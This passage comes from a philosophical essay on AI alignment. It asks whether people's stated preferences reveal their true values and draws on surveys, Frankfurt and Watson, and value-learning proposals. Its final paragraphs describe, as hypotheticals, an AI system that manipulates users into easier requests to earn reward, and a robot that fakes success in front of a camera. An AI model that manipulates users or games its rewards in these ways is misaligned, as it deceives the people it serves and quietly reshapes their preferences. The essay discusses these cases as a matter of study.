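People's present views about idealisation are easier to study. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States on eight moral questions, including abortion, incest, closed borders and eating meat. The sample was not representative of the country. About 20% of respondents strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed.

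They then asked whether people would change their views if a relevant fact were different. Most of those who didn't think early abortion was immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. Some said they would change their minds about eating meat if animals had human-like consciousness. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a given question in the next ten years, and most also said their views hadn't changed much in the last ten.

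Taken at face value, these answers suggest that full information would change fewer moral claims than idealisers might expect, so many claims would already be good estimates of idealised preferences. But the respondents were predicting their own reactions to a sentence in a questionnaire, which is very different from Brandt's repeated, vivid confrontation with the facts. People's reports that they haven't changed their minds are also somewhat suspect, since Bem and McConnell's students misremembered their earlier opinions.

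Hobbhahn and Landgrebe acknowledge that they may also have picked facts that didn't matter to the respondents, although they used free-text answers from earlier versions to choose them. Someone who bases their view of abortion on a woman's right to control her body has little reason to change it on learning about fetal consciousness. Which facts are relevant depends partly on what a person already values, which is awkward for accounts that define true values by the relevant facts.

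Survey respondents also judged whether each of seven procedures leads to good social policy: democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts. On average, they viewed all seven favourably. They were more favourable when they imagined a future society of very clever, well-educated and well-meaning people, and less favourable when told the procedure would reach the opposite of their own view. Even when the procedure reached the opposite of their view on abortion, average opinion stayed positive for all but friends and family.

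People may have accepted the procedures partly because they expected the results to favor their own views. Most thought each procedure would produce results slightly closer to their views than the present ones, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more. The correlations were all below .5, so this expectation probably isn't the whole explanation. Some of the approval may also reflect survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever they are asked.

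In a follow-up, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe looked for conditions under which the agreement would disappear. Small changes in wording made little difference. People agreed less when the decision-makers' moral or political views differed from their own, or when the question reminded them that people have flaws. They agreed much less when the clever and well-meaning decision-makers were AIs instead of humans. This is a problem for coherent extrapolated volition if it is meant to be a proposal people would accept in advance, because a machine does the extrapolating.

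People were somewhat more open to reflection by machines when asked how to instruct an AI. In a third survey of 1,000 people, again called *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, letting the company that made the AI decide was generally rated worst. Options involving reflection generally did better than the others. One option, close to Railton's adviser, was for the AI to do what its users would do if they had a very long time to think. The most consistently popular option, though, was for the AI to consider many outcomes and choose the best one for society. This would match people's idealised preferences only if they would all want what is best for society after enough thought.

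Most of these questions were about settling disagreements between people, which is different from finding out what one person values. Democracy was the most popular procedure in the first survey, but someone can accept an election result without thinking that the majority has discovered her true values. Thinking for a long time is the procedure most like idealisation. Respondents liked it about equally in the present and in the imagined future society, perhaps because they believe it improves anyone's values or because few people object to thinking.

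"I would accept what I concluded after long reflection" is itself a stated preference. It can be sincere, and it gives a good reason to let reflection settle a question. But a person who says it may still recoil if reflection leads her to a view of abortion that she now finds appalling. Her commitment to reflection would then conflict with her current view of abortion, and having made the commitment wouldn't show which of the two she should give up.

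## True values as the desires a person identifies with

Someone torn between a commitment to reflection and her present view of abortion may feel that one of them is more truly hers. Several philosophers have tried to explain this feeling by asking which of her present desires she identifies with. If they are right, Mara's true values could be the desires she identifies with, and we could find them without imagining a better-informed Mara.

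### The unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt published the best-known version of this account in 1971. Watson reprinted Frankfurt's essay with his own reply in *Free Will* (1982).

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat or sleep. People also have second-order desires, which are about their desires. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug, so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt's account relies on a narrower kind, the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. The doctor has no such volition for the craving.

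Frankfurt then imagines three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always fights it but loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to win. By siding with that desire, he makes it "more truly his own", and can meaningfully say that the force that moves him to take the drug is not his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has both desires but doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

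An observer who recorded only the addicts' choices would see men who always take the drug, but asking them would reveal the difference. On this account, the unwilling addict's claim that he doesn't really want the drug can be true even if he never refuses it. This supports treating preference claims as evidence, though Frankfurt accepts that people can deceive themselves about second-order desires too. Mara's four meat lunches went against her will if she wants her concern for animals to decide what she eats. If she doesn't care which desire she acts on, neither counts as her true value more than the other.

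In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes a man who suddenly has a desire to kill the son he loves. The man is horrified and does all he can to stop the desire from affecting him. Frankfurt thinks the man has no reason to kill his son, not even a weak one that his love outweighs, because he doesn't accept the desire as his own. It is more like a muscle spasm. Accepting a desire doesn't require approving of it, since people accept some desires "in weary resignation". It doesn't require effort either, and people usually do it without noticing.

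Frankfurt also distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. Someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. To care about something is to want to keep wanting it and to be disposed to revive the desire if it fades. We could therefore ask Mara whether she would mind losing her unease about animals. If she would be relieved, she probably doesn't care about animals in Frankfurt's sense, even if the unease affects what she eats for lunch. Her answer would be another preference claim, but we would learn more from it than from "I prefer vegetarian lunches".

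### Wanting and valuing

Watson thinks the important distinction is between desiring something and valuing it, which involves judging it good. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in doing so. More often, people see some value in what they want, but want it more strongly than they think it deserves.

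Upbringing can also leave people with desires they don't endorse. Watson describes someone who recoils from divorce, and would feel guilty about it, but sees no justification for staying married. This makes Mara's regrets weaker evidence than they seemed. If she grew up in a vegetarian family, she might regret eating meat without thinking there was anything wrong with it.

For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. This makes true values very close to preference claims, because a calm and honest statement of what matters is nearly what makes something a value. The two can still differ, since words alone don't show whether the speaker is deceiving herself. Watson also holds that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, that would be evidence against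 it being their value.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Watson later conceded that people can freely do something other than what they value most. Mara might judge the vegetarian dish better and still take roast chicken on her birthday, without feeling that the desire was alien to her. The desire would be fully her own even though it didn't match her judgement of what is best. What Mara identifies with can therefore differ from what she values, so someone who asks for her true values has to say which they mean.

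### Why a second-order desire should count for more

Watson objects that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If the addict's desire to refrain needs the support of a second-order desire to be truly his, the second-order desire seems to need the support of a third-order one, and so on without end. Adding higher-order desires just increases the number of competing desires. The addict could also be a wanton about his second-order desires, and not care which of them wins.

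Frankfurt's first answer was that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher levels, leaving no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, since it seems to forbid the question without answering it. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces Frankfurt's later attempts to answer it. In 1988, Frankfurt compared identification to checking a sum. Someone who has checked the total, and has no reason to expect a different one, can stop without being arbitrary. This is a better answer, but a sum has a correct total that checking can confirm, and it is less clear what Mara would be confirming if she kept examining her wants.

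By 1992, Frankfurt was relying on satisfaction, which means having no tendency to change one's state of mind. It is closely tied to his idea of wholeheartedness, in which a person may still have conflicting desires but is undivided about which to side with. Satisfaction requires no further desire, belief or decision, so it doesn't start a new regress. But as Peeters reports, the philosopher David Velleman objected that people may also have no inclination to change because they are depressed. An addict who despaired and stopped fighting his craving could then count as identifying with it. People can also fail to resist because they haven't noticed anything wrong, like the Swedes who accepted altered versions of their own political opinions.

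Velleman also compares identification to repression. Freud's patient the Rat Man both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. In Velleman's view, disowning the hatred made the man ill, and Frankfurt's account recommends doing much the same thing. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, whereas someone can reject a desire while fully aware of it. That is a fair reply, but Velleman also thinks that people who identify with some of their motives mistake an ideal of themselves for what they are. In *Self to Self* (Velleman 2020), he denies that what people care about gives each of them an essence, and calls the impression that it does misleading.

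Watson's account has a similar problem. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper argues that unless Watson can give reasons for holding the values he calls rational, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. Watson also raises a problem about where attitudes come from. The state conditions the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* from birth, yet they could have second-order volitions and act on them. Watson admits that his own account doesn't deal with such cases either.

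These objections show that neither philosopher has fully explained why the desires a person identifies with should have authority over the rest. They are much weaker evidence that identification isn't real, since the unwilling addict plainly differs from the wanton. We could find out that Mara sides with her concern for animals without knowing whether that gives her a reason to act on it. Frankfurt also thinks that a person whose second-order desires conflict may have no second-order volition, so if Mara wants to be principled about food but also easy-going, the account may not give her a true value about lunch.

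### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and then begins to feel guilty. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men looking for runaway slaves, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, meaning one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproves of. Huck grew up among people who treated slaves as property, and it has never occurred to him to question this.

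If Huck's values are the principles he would state, they are those of slave-owning Missouri, and his sympathy is an urge that overcame his judgement. Frankfurt's early account gives the same result if Huck wanted his conscience to determine what he did. Many readers think instead that his sympathy shows who he really is. Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart" and "a deformed conscience".

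Someone who accepts that Huck did the right thing in spite of his values can still ask whether he deserves any credit for it. James Montmarquet argued that Huck doesn't, because Huck didn't believe he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that argument.

Huck's principles may not have been his values in Watson's sense, though. He absorbed them from the people around him, and they may be closer to the aversion to divorce than to a considered view of how to live. Huck also realises that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides to do whatever comes handiest from then on. If he has stopped resisting his sympathy, it may have become his own by Frankfurt's later standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) mentions another view, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's, which emphasises how well a state is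 integrated with the rest of a person's mind. Huck's friendship with Jim is probably connected to more of what he feels and does than his opinions about property are. His case is therefore a good reason not to equate true values with stated principles, but a weaker objection to the idea that some desires are more a person's own than others.

A different boy might sincerely say that slavery is wrong but, when the two men appear, hand Jim over in a moment of spite. Like Huck, he would be acting on a feeling against his stated principle, but few people would say that the spite showed who he really was. Readers may think Huck's sympathy shows who he really is mainly because they approve of it.

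### What people place in the true self

Psychologists Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this possibility by asking people how far various behaviours reflected another person's "true self". Participants saw more of the true self in behaviour they considered morally good. Their answers also depended on their own values. When a man felt attracted to other men but believed homosexuality was wrong, liberals were more likely to see the attraction as part of his true self, and conservatives were more likely to see the belief as part of it.

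*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first two studies. About 800 people rated how far changes in someone's behaviour reflected that person's true self. Morally good changes averaged 68.4 and bad ones 54.9, according to *Reply to decision letter #372*, a response to the replication's reviewers. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, so the ratings overlapped a good deal. When people had to choose between answers, the effect was smaller than in the original study. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports 0.20, compared with 0.39 originally, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum).

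Approval doesn't explain the whole pattern, because ratings for morally neutral changes were lower than those for both good and bad changes. If people placed whatever they approved of in the true self, the neutral ratings should have fallen in between. People seem to regard morality as central to who someone is, and to favour the good side of it. That fits work by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, in which participants imagined various changes in another person's traits and thought that moral changes would most alter who the person was. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe this work as perhaps the most direct test of morality's role in identity.

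Belief in a good true self doesn't seem limited to optimists or to one culture. Americans with a low opinion of humanity also tend to hold it, and a comparison of people in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia found effects of similar size in all four countries.

The same bias affects judgements about values. Earlier studies found that people's moral views influence whether they think someone values a thing, is happy or has shown weakness of will. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) ran five experiments using the original materials to test whether beliefs about the true self could explain these findings. Their results suggest that people who say "deep down, she values honesty" may be relying partly on their own opinion of honesty.

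### Whether "true values" only records approval

These findings support a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it. People's answers about what someone truly values depend partly on what they themselves consider good, but what Mara values shouldn't depend on her observers' views. If people's confidence in true values rests mainly on their own views of what is good, it may be better evidence about the observers than about Mara.

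Bias in how people attribute a true self doesn't show that no one has one. Parents tend to overrate their children's musical talent, but some children are talented. The experiments measured beliefs about the true self, not whether it exists. But we can check a child's talent by asking a stranger to listen, and there is no comparable test for a true self. This defense of the true self therefore works best for accounts that specify something else to look for. On Frankfurt's account, we look for what a person wants to be moved by, so the willing addict's craving is his own no matter how much observers disapprove.

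The experiments may still weaken the case for Frankfurt's account, because much of its appeal comes from examples in which readers favour the same desire as the person in the story. Most readers want the addict to give up the drug and the father to spare his son. Researchers could compare the unwilling addict with a gangster who wants to be rid of his own pity. If people said that the craving was alien to the addict but that the pity was part of the gangster's true self, their intuitions about the addict would be poor evidence for Frankfurt's view.

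Approval has a different role when people judge their own desires. If Mara considers which of her wants are truly hers, she will probably favour the ones she thinks are good. On Watson's account this needn't be a bias, since judging something good is a large part of valuing it. But a colleague is biased if he uses *his* idea of what is good to decide what she values. He can check for this by imagining that she had said she preferred steak, but kept choosing the lentils and regretted it each time. If he would then go by what she chose rather than what she said, he should ask why he goes by what she says now.

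## Relying on preference claims without settling the question

A canteen manager has to order Mara's lunch even though nobody has settled what her true values are, or whether she has any. Researchers have proposed several ways to use preference claims like hers while leaving that question open. Most of these researchers are concerned with machines, but the manager's problem is much the same.

### When the measures come apart

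Stuart Armstrong proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't show which choices reflect what a person wants and which are mistakes. He considers four practical ways to find out what someone values: asking them, watching what they choose, looking at emotions such as regret, and working out what they would conclude under ideal conditions. In everyday life these methods roughly agree, since people who regret something usually say it was bad and try not to do it again.

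Armstrong compares the four methods to weather measurements in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Temperature, wind speed, cloud cover and air pressure distinguish the two equally well there, so they seem interchangeable until the first rainy day, when they give conflicting results.

Powerful AI could change people's lives enough to have a similar effect. Armstrong hopes it will, because a world without absolute poverty would also be very unfamiliar. People's claims might then favour one future, their choices another and their regrets a third. Armstrong thinks it would be a mistake to ask which of these to follow, because none of them would necessarily reflect anything deeper. So a measure that is convenient now could fail when the most depends on it.

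Measures of preference already disagree at times, as the audit of Twitter's feed showed, but people are often good at knowing which ones to ignore. In court, they don't automatically believe what a defendant says. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose baseball games in 1919, and anyone who knew that wouldn't treat their errors as failed attempts to win. But nobody can state a general rule for these exceptions, and people disagree about some of them. Armstrong concludes that we need a theory of what human values are.

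A critic suggested leaving the theory to idealised versions of ourselves. Armstrong replied that we can already describe ways their deliberations might go wrong, such as social pressure within the group, so we can't *define* human values as whatever they decide.

The warning is convincing, but it doesn't show that we need a complete theory before relying on preference claims. When the instruments disagree, the townspeople at least learn that the weather is new and can be more careful. It is more worrying when the measures all go wrong together and nothing reveals the problem.

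### Asking people how they want to be interpreted

Charlie Steiner argued that people have no single set of true values, and he thinks value learning should do without them. *Goodhart* proposes judging a method partly by whether it interprets people the way they want. If Mara says "Don't count the days when I just grabbed the nearest plate", she expresses what Steiner calls a meta-preference. On this view, her request needs no deeper justification.

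Where reasonable interpretations of a person give wildly different results, Steiner thinks that the idea of the person having preferences has broken down, and that a machine should avoid bringing about such conditions. Steiner therefore asks four things of any method:

- whether it responds to the full range of what people care about
- whether it lets them say how they want to be interpreted
- whether it is cautious about unfamiliar conditions
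- whether it avoids obviously bad results

Close supervision does fairly well by these standards as long as the supervisors understand what they see. A trainer who rewards dolphins for each piece of rubbish they collect may teach them to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces, but can prevent this by inspecting the whole pool before giving the reward. In one experiment, people training a robot to pick up a ball rewarded it for putting its hand between the ball and the camera, because the robot looked as though it had succeeded. Steiner also considers machines that imitate human reasoning. These would share people's caution and many of their concerns, but might lose both if designers pushed them far beyond human ability.

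The proposal is circular, as Steiner accepts. To learn how Mara wants to be interpreted, a machine has to interpret something she says or does. This may be harmless if different starting points lead to similar results, but nobody knows whether they do. Her meta-preferences could also depend on how the question is worded as much as her preferences about lunch do. A commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want machines to invent new technologies.

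Steiner's list of unsolved problems includes how to elicit meta-preferences and how to turn them into changes in a learning procedure. So for now the approach offers a way to compare methods but doesn't supply one. It is also closer to Armstrong's view than it first seems, since Steiner credits Armstrong with the idea that human preferences are underdefined and that people can settle them in a way that seems good to them.

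### Preferences as evidence about reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that machines should satisfy them. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons. On this view, preferences are evidence about these but not the final standard.

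Many systems that learn from people use a formula for how people choose. The probability of choosing option *c* is proportional to exp(β*U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is how much the person wants *c*, and β is how reliably they act on what they want. If β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing what they want most. Researchers apply the same formula to stated comparisons.

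Mara took the vegetarian dish six times and the meat four times. If those are her usual odds, then β times the difference in how much she wants the two dishes is the logarithm of 6/4, or about 0.4. But she could want the vegetarian dish only slightly more and choose carefully (a high β), or want it much more and choose carelessly (a low β). The formula also doesn't represent people who can't compare the dishes. If such a person picked each dish half the time, the formula would treat the two as equally good.

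Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Mara would evaluate each dish separately for taste, cost and harm to animals. She would then weigh these against each other, perhaps differently in different settings and perhaps without reaching a full ranking. Finally, she would choose. When she says "I prefer vegetarian lunches", she is reporting the result of the weighing. A manager who knows only that result can't tell whether she would eat meat grown without animals, but one who knows her reasons can make a good guess.

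This is a good argument for asking people why they prefer something, but people often explain their preferences badly, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reason can justify an action without having caused it. Mara's concern for animals could justify her lunch even on a day when she took it because it came first. If she sincerely accepts that reason, it may still help predict what she would endorse, though it is less useful for predicting what she will eat.

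They also argue that a machine should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers are good evidence about what they would enjoy, but not about whether a chatbot should do this, since writers have a stake too. Similarly, the people who rate chatbots' answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than saying what they would want for themselves.

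On this account, a good assistant admits that it is unsure what its user wants, doesn't pretend to know which option is better when a choice is hard, and refuses to harm other people. None of this requires a theory of true values. But people negotiate norms largely by saying what they want and what they would accept, so the problems with preference claims return in the negotiation, and people with little power may settle for very little. Where people haven't agreed on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use the norms those people *would* agree on. That requires some view of the conditions in which the agreement would take place, much as idealised preferences do.

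### Interviews and values cards

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to record values more directly. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, they describe a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, counting only what matters to them beyond the choice itself. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

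The study recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account.

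If the participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good thing it was meant to protect. It could also ask for a personal story, or ask what someone the participant admired would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card" that the participant could edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card.

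To link the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, such as from instilling discipline in a child to igniting the child's curiosity. Participants said whether each person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew a link from the first value to the second. After merging duplicates, they had a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links.

They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. It passes support along chains of links, so if people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and a third value wiser than curiosity, the votes for curiosity also help the third value. As a result, values that few people would have thought of themselves can rise in the ranking. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more votes came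 in, although nobody had designated these participants as experts.

Some 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value's position was fair when they saw it next to others in the graph. These results are encouraging, but people also accept views they never expressed, as the choice blindness experiments showed. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman didn't compare the cards with what participants did in their own lives. They also acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, which the model wrote to make each change look like a gain in wisdom.

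One published interview shows how a card can misrepresent someone. The participant, a Christian, first said that the girl would be committing murder. The chatbot eventually produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant agreed with this for Christians, but said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". The participant objected again but finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting their value.

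That assurance is hard to reconcile with the project's aim of combining everyone's cards into one graph for guiding a model. The participant had also clearly stated a preference that was left off the card. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman class statements such as "abortion is murder" as ideological and look for a more personal value behind them. This can reveal common ground that is hard to see from slogans alone. But some people mean their slogans literally, and a method that sets such statements aside will overstate how much people agree.

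### Work since 2024

The 2024 study didn't test whether people would prefer a model trained on such a graph. Its three authors have since written *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) with Zhi-Xuan and many others, about aligning institutions as well as AI. As Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, *Full-Stack Alignment* distinguishes "thin" values, which come with little justification, from "thick" ones, which include information about why they should count as norms. A machine that follows thin values could adopt norms that arose from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. Asking for a justification should help, although a manipulated person may be able to give one.

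Li also describes a 2025 study of tests meant to measure which culture's values a language model reflects. The results depended heavily on how the researchers ran the tests. So even if we had a good record of what people value, we would still need a way to check whether a machine had adopted those values.

Most research on aligning AI has been less careful about the difference between preferences and values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Two reviewers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. The table gives some of the findings and how often the reviewers agreed.

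| Finding | Share of papers | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses some form of utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Doesn't say which people's values | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

The finding about preferences is among the more reliable. The 79% figure is less reliable, because three-quarters agreement isn't much better than chance when reviewers give most papers the same answer. The reviewers hardly agreed on whether papers treat values as unchanging. Smart and colleagues describe overall agreement as about 85%, but the fifteen figures they report average about 70%.

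The sample also favours preferences, because the reviewers started from four influential papers on training models with people's comparisons between answers, then looked at papers that cite them. The review is therefore good evidence about one large and influential line of research, but not about everyone who works on alignment. Still, *Understanding the process of human AI value alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, also found that researchers often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely.

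In one of the four starting papers, Long Ouyang and colleagues said that their method aligned a model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their paid raters and researchers, and not with human values more broadly. It seems sensible to leave values undefined in this way. The mistake is to train a model on the same kind of data and then describe it as aligned with human values.

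### Overriding people and taking them at their word

A helper who doesn't know what Mara truly values can make two opposite mistakes. One is to override her stated preference for her own good, which is paternalism. The other is to do what she asks when her request comes from manipulation or deprivation.

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have both argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. Suppose a woman whose family never let her go to school says she has no wish to learn to read. Her claim may be sincere, stable and consistent with everything she does. Treating it as conclusive would let her family justify keeping her out of school by citing a preference that resulted from it.

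But forcing her into a classroom because she "truly" wants to read would require knowing something about her that none of the accounts of true values can yet establish. Such paternalism is also hard to correct, because anyone convinced that she is confused can treat her protests as part of the confusion instead of as evidence that they are wrong about her.

A better response is often to change her circumstances and ask again. Someone could open a free class nearby, make sure her family won't punish her for going, and let her try it for a month. If she still isn't interested, we have much more reason to accept what she says. The trial gives her a comparison she lacked before and leaves the decision to her, although it doesn't reveal a preference free of all influence, because the class will influence her too.

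When manipulation is the concern, we can instead ask whether the person would withdraw the claim on learning how someone had influenced it. A man who wants to buy a car because the seller lied about its mileage will probably change his mind when he finds out. This test relies on his own reaction, so it doesn't need a theory of his true values. It works less well for deprivation, since the woman may know why she never learned to read and still not want to. It can also fail if the manipulation was so thorough that the person approves of it.

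Sometimes there is no time to look further into a stated preference, or the decision can't be undone. If someone wants to give all their savings to a person they met last week, a bank that delays the payment for a few days interferes much less than one that refuses it. The case for delay is stronger when the harm would be permanent and there are specific signs of pressure, which don't include disapproval of the choice. In general, it seems safer to start from what people say and require a good reason to depart from it, because people can revise their own claims but may have no say in someone else's theory of their true values.

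Zhi-Xuan and colleagues face this choice too. They want a good assistant to sometimes put a user's values ahead of the user's immediate requests, and to let those values change without manipulating them. They admit it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The moral graph has a similar problem, because a model that follows it might answer someone according to a value that other people judged wiser than theirs. When the researchers asked participants in that position, 89% endorsed the other value, but about one in nine didn't.

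A further danger is that machines that talk to people can influence the claims they are supposed to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a system that is rewarded for carrying out its user's instructions. If it also takes future rewards into account, it has an incentive to persuade the user to give easier instructions. A canteen system rewarded for Mara's satisfaction might gradually talk her into liking whatever was cheapest to cook. She would then ask for that dish, choose it and feel no regret. Armstrong's measures would all agree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. A record of what she said before the system began talking to her might, though she could also have changed her mind for good reasons.
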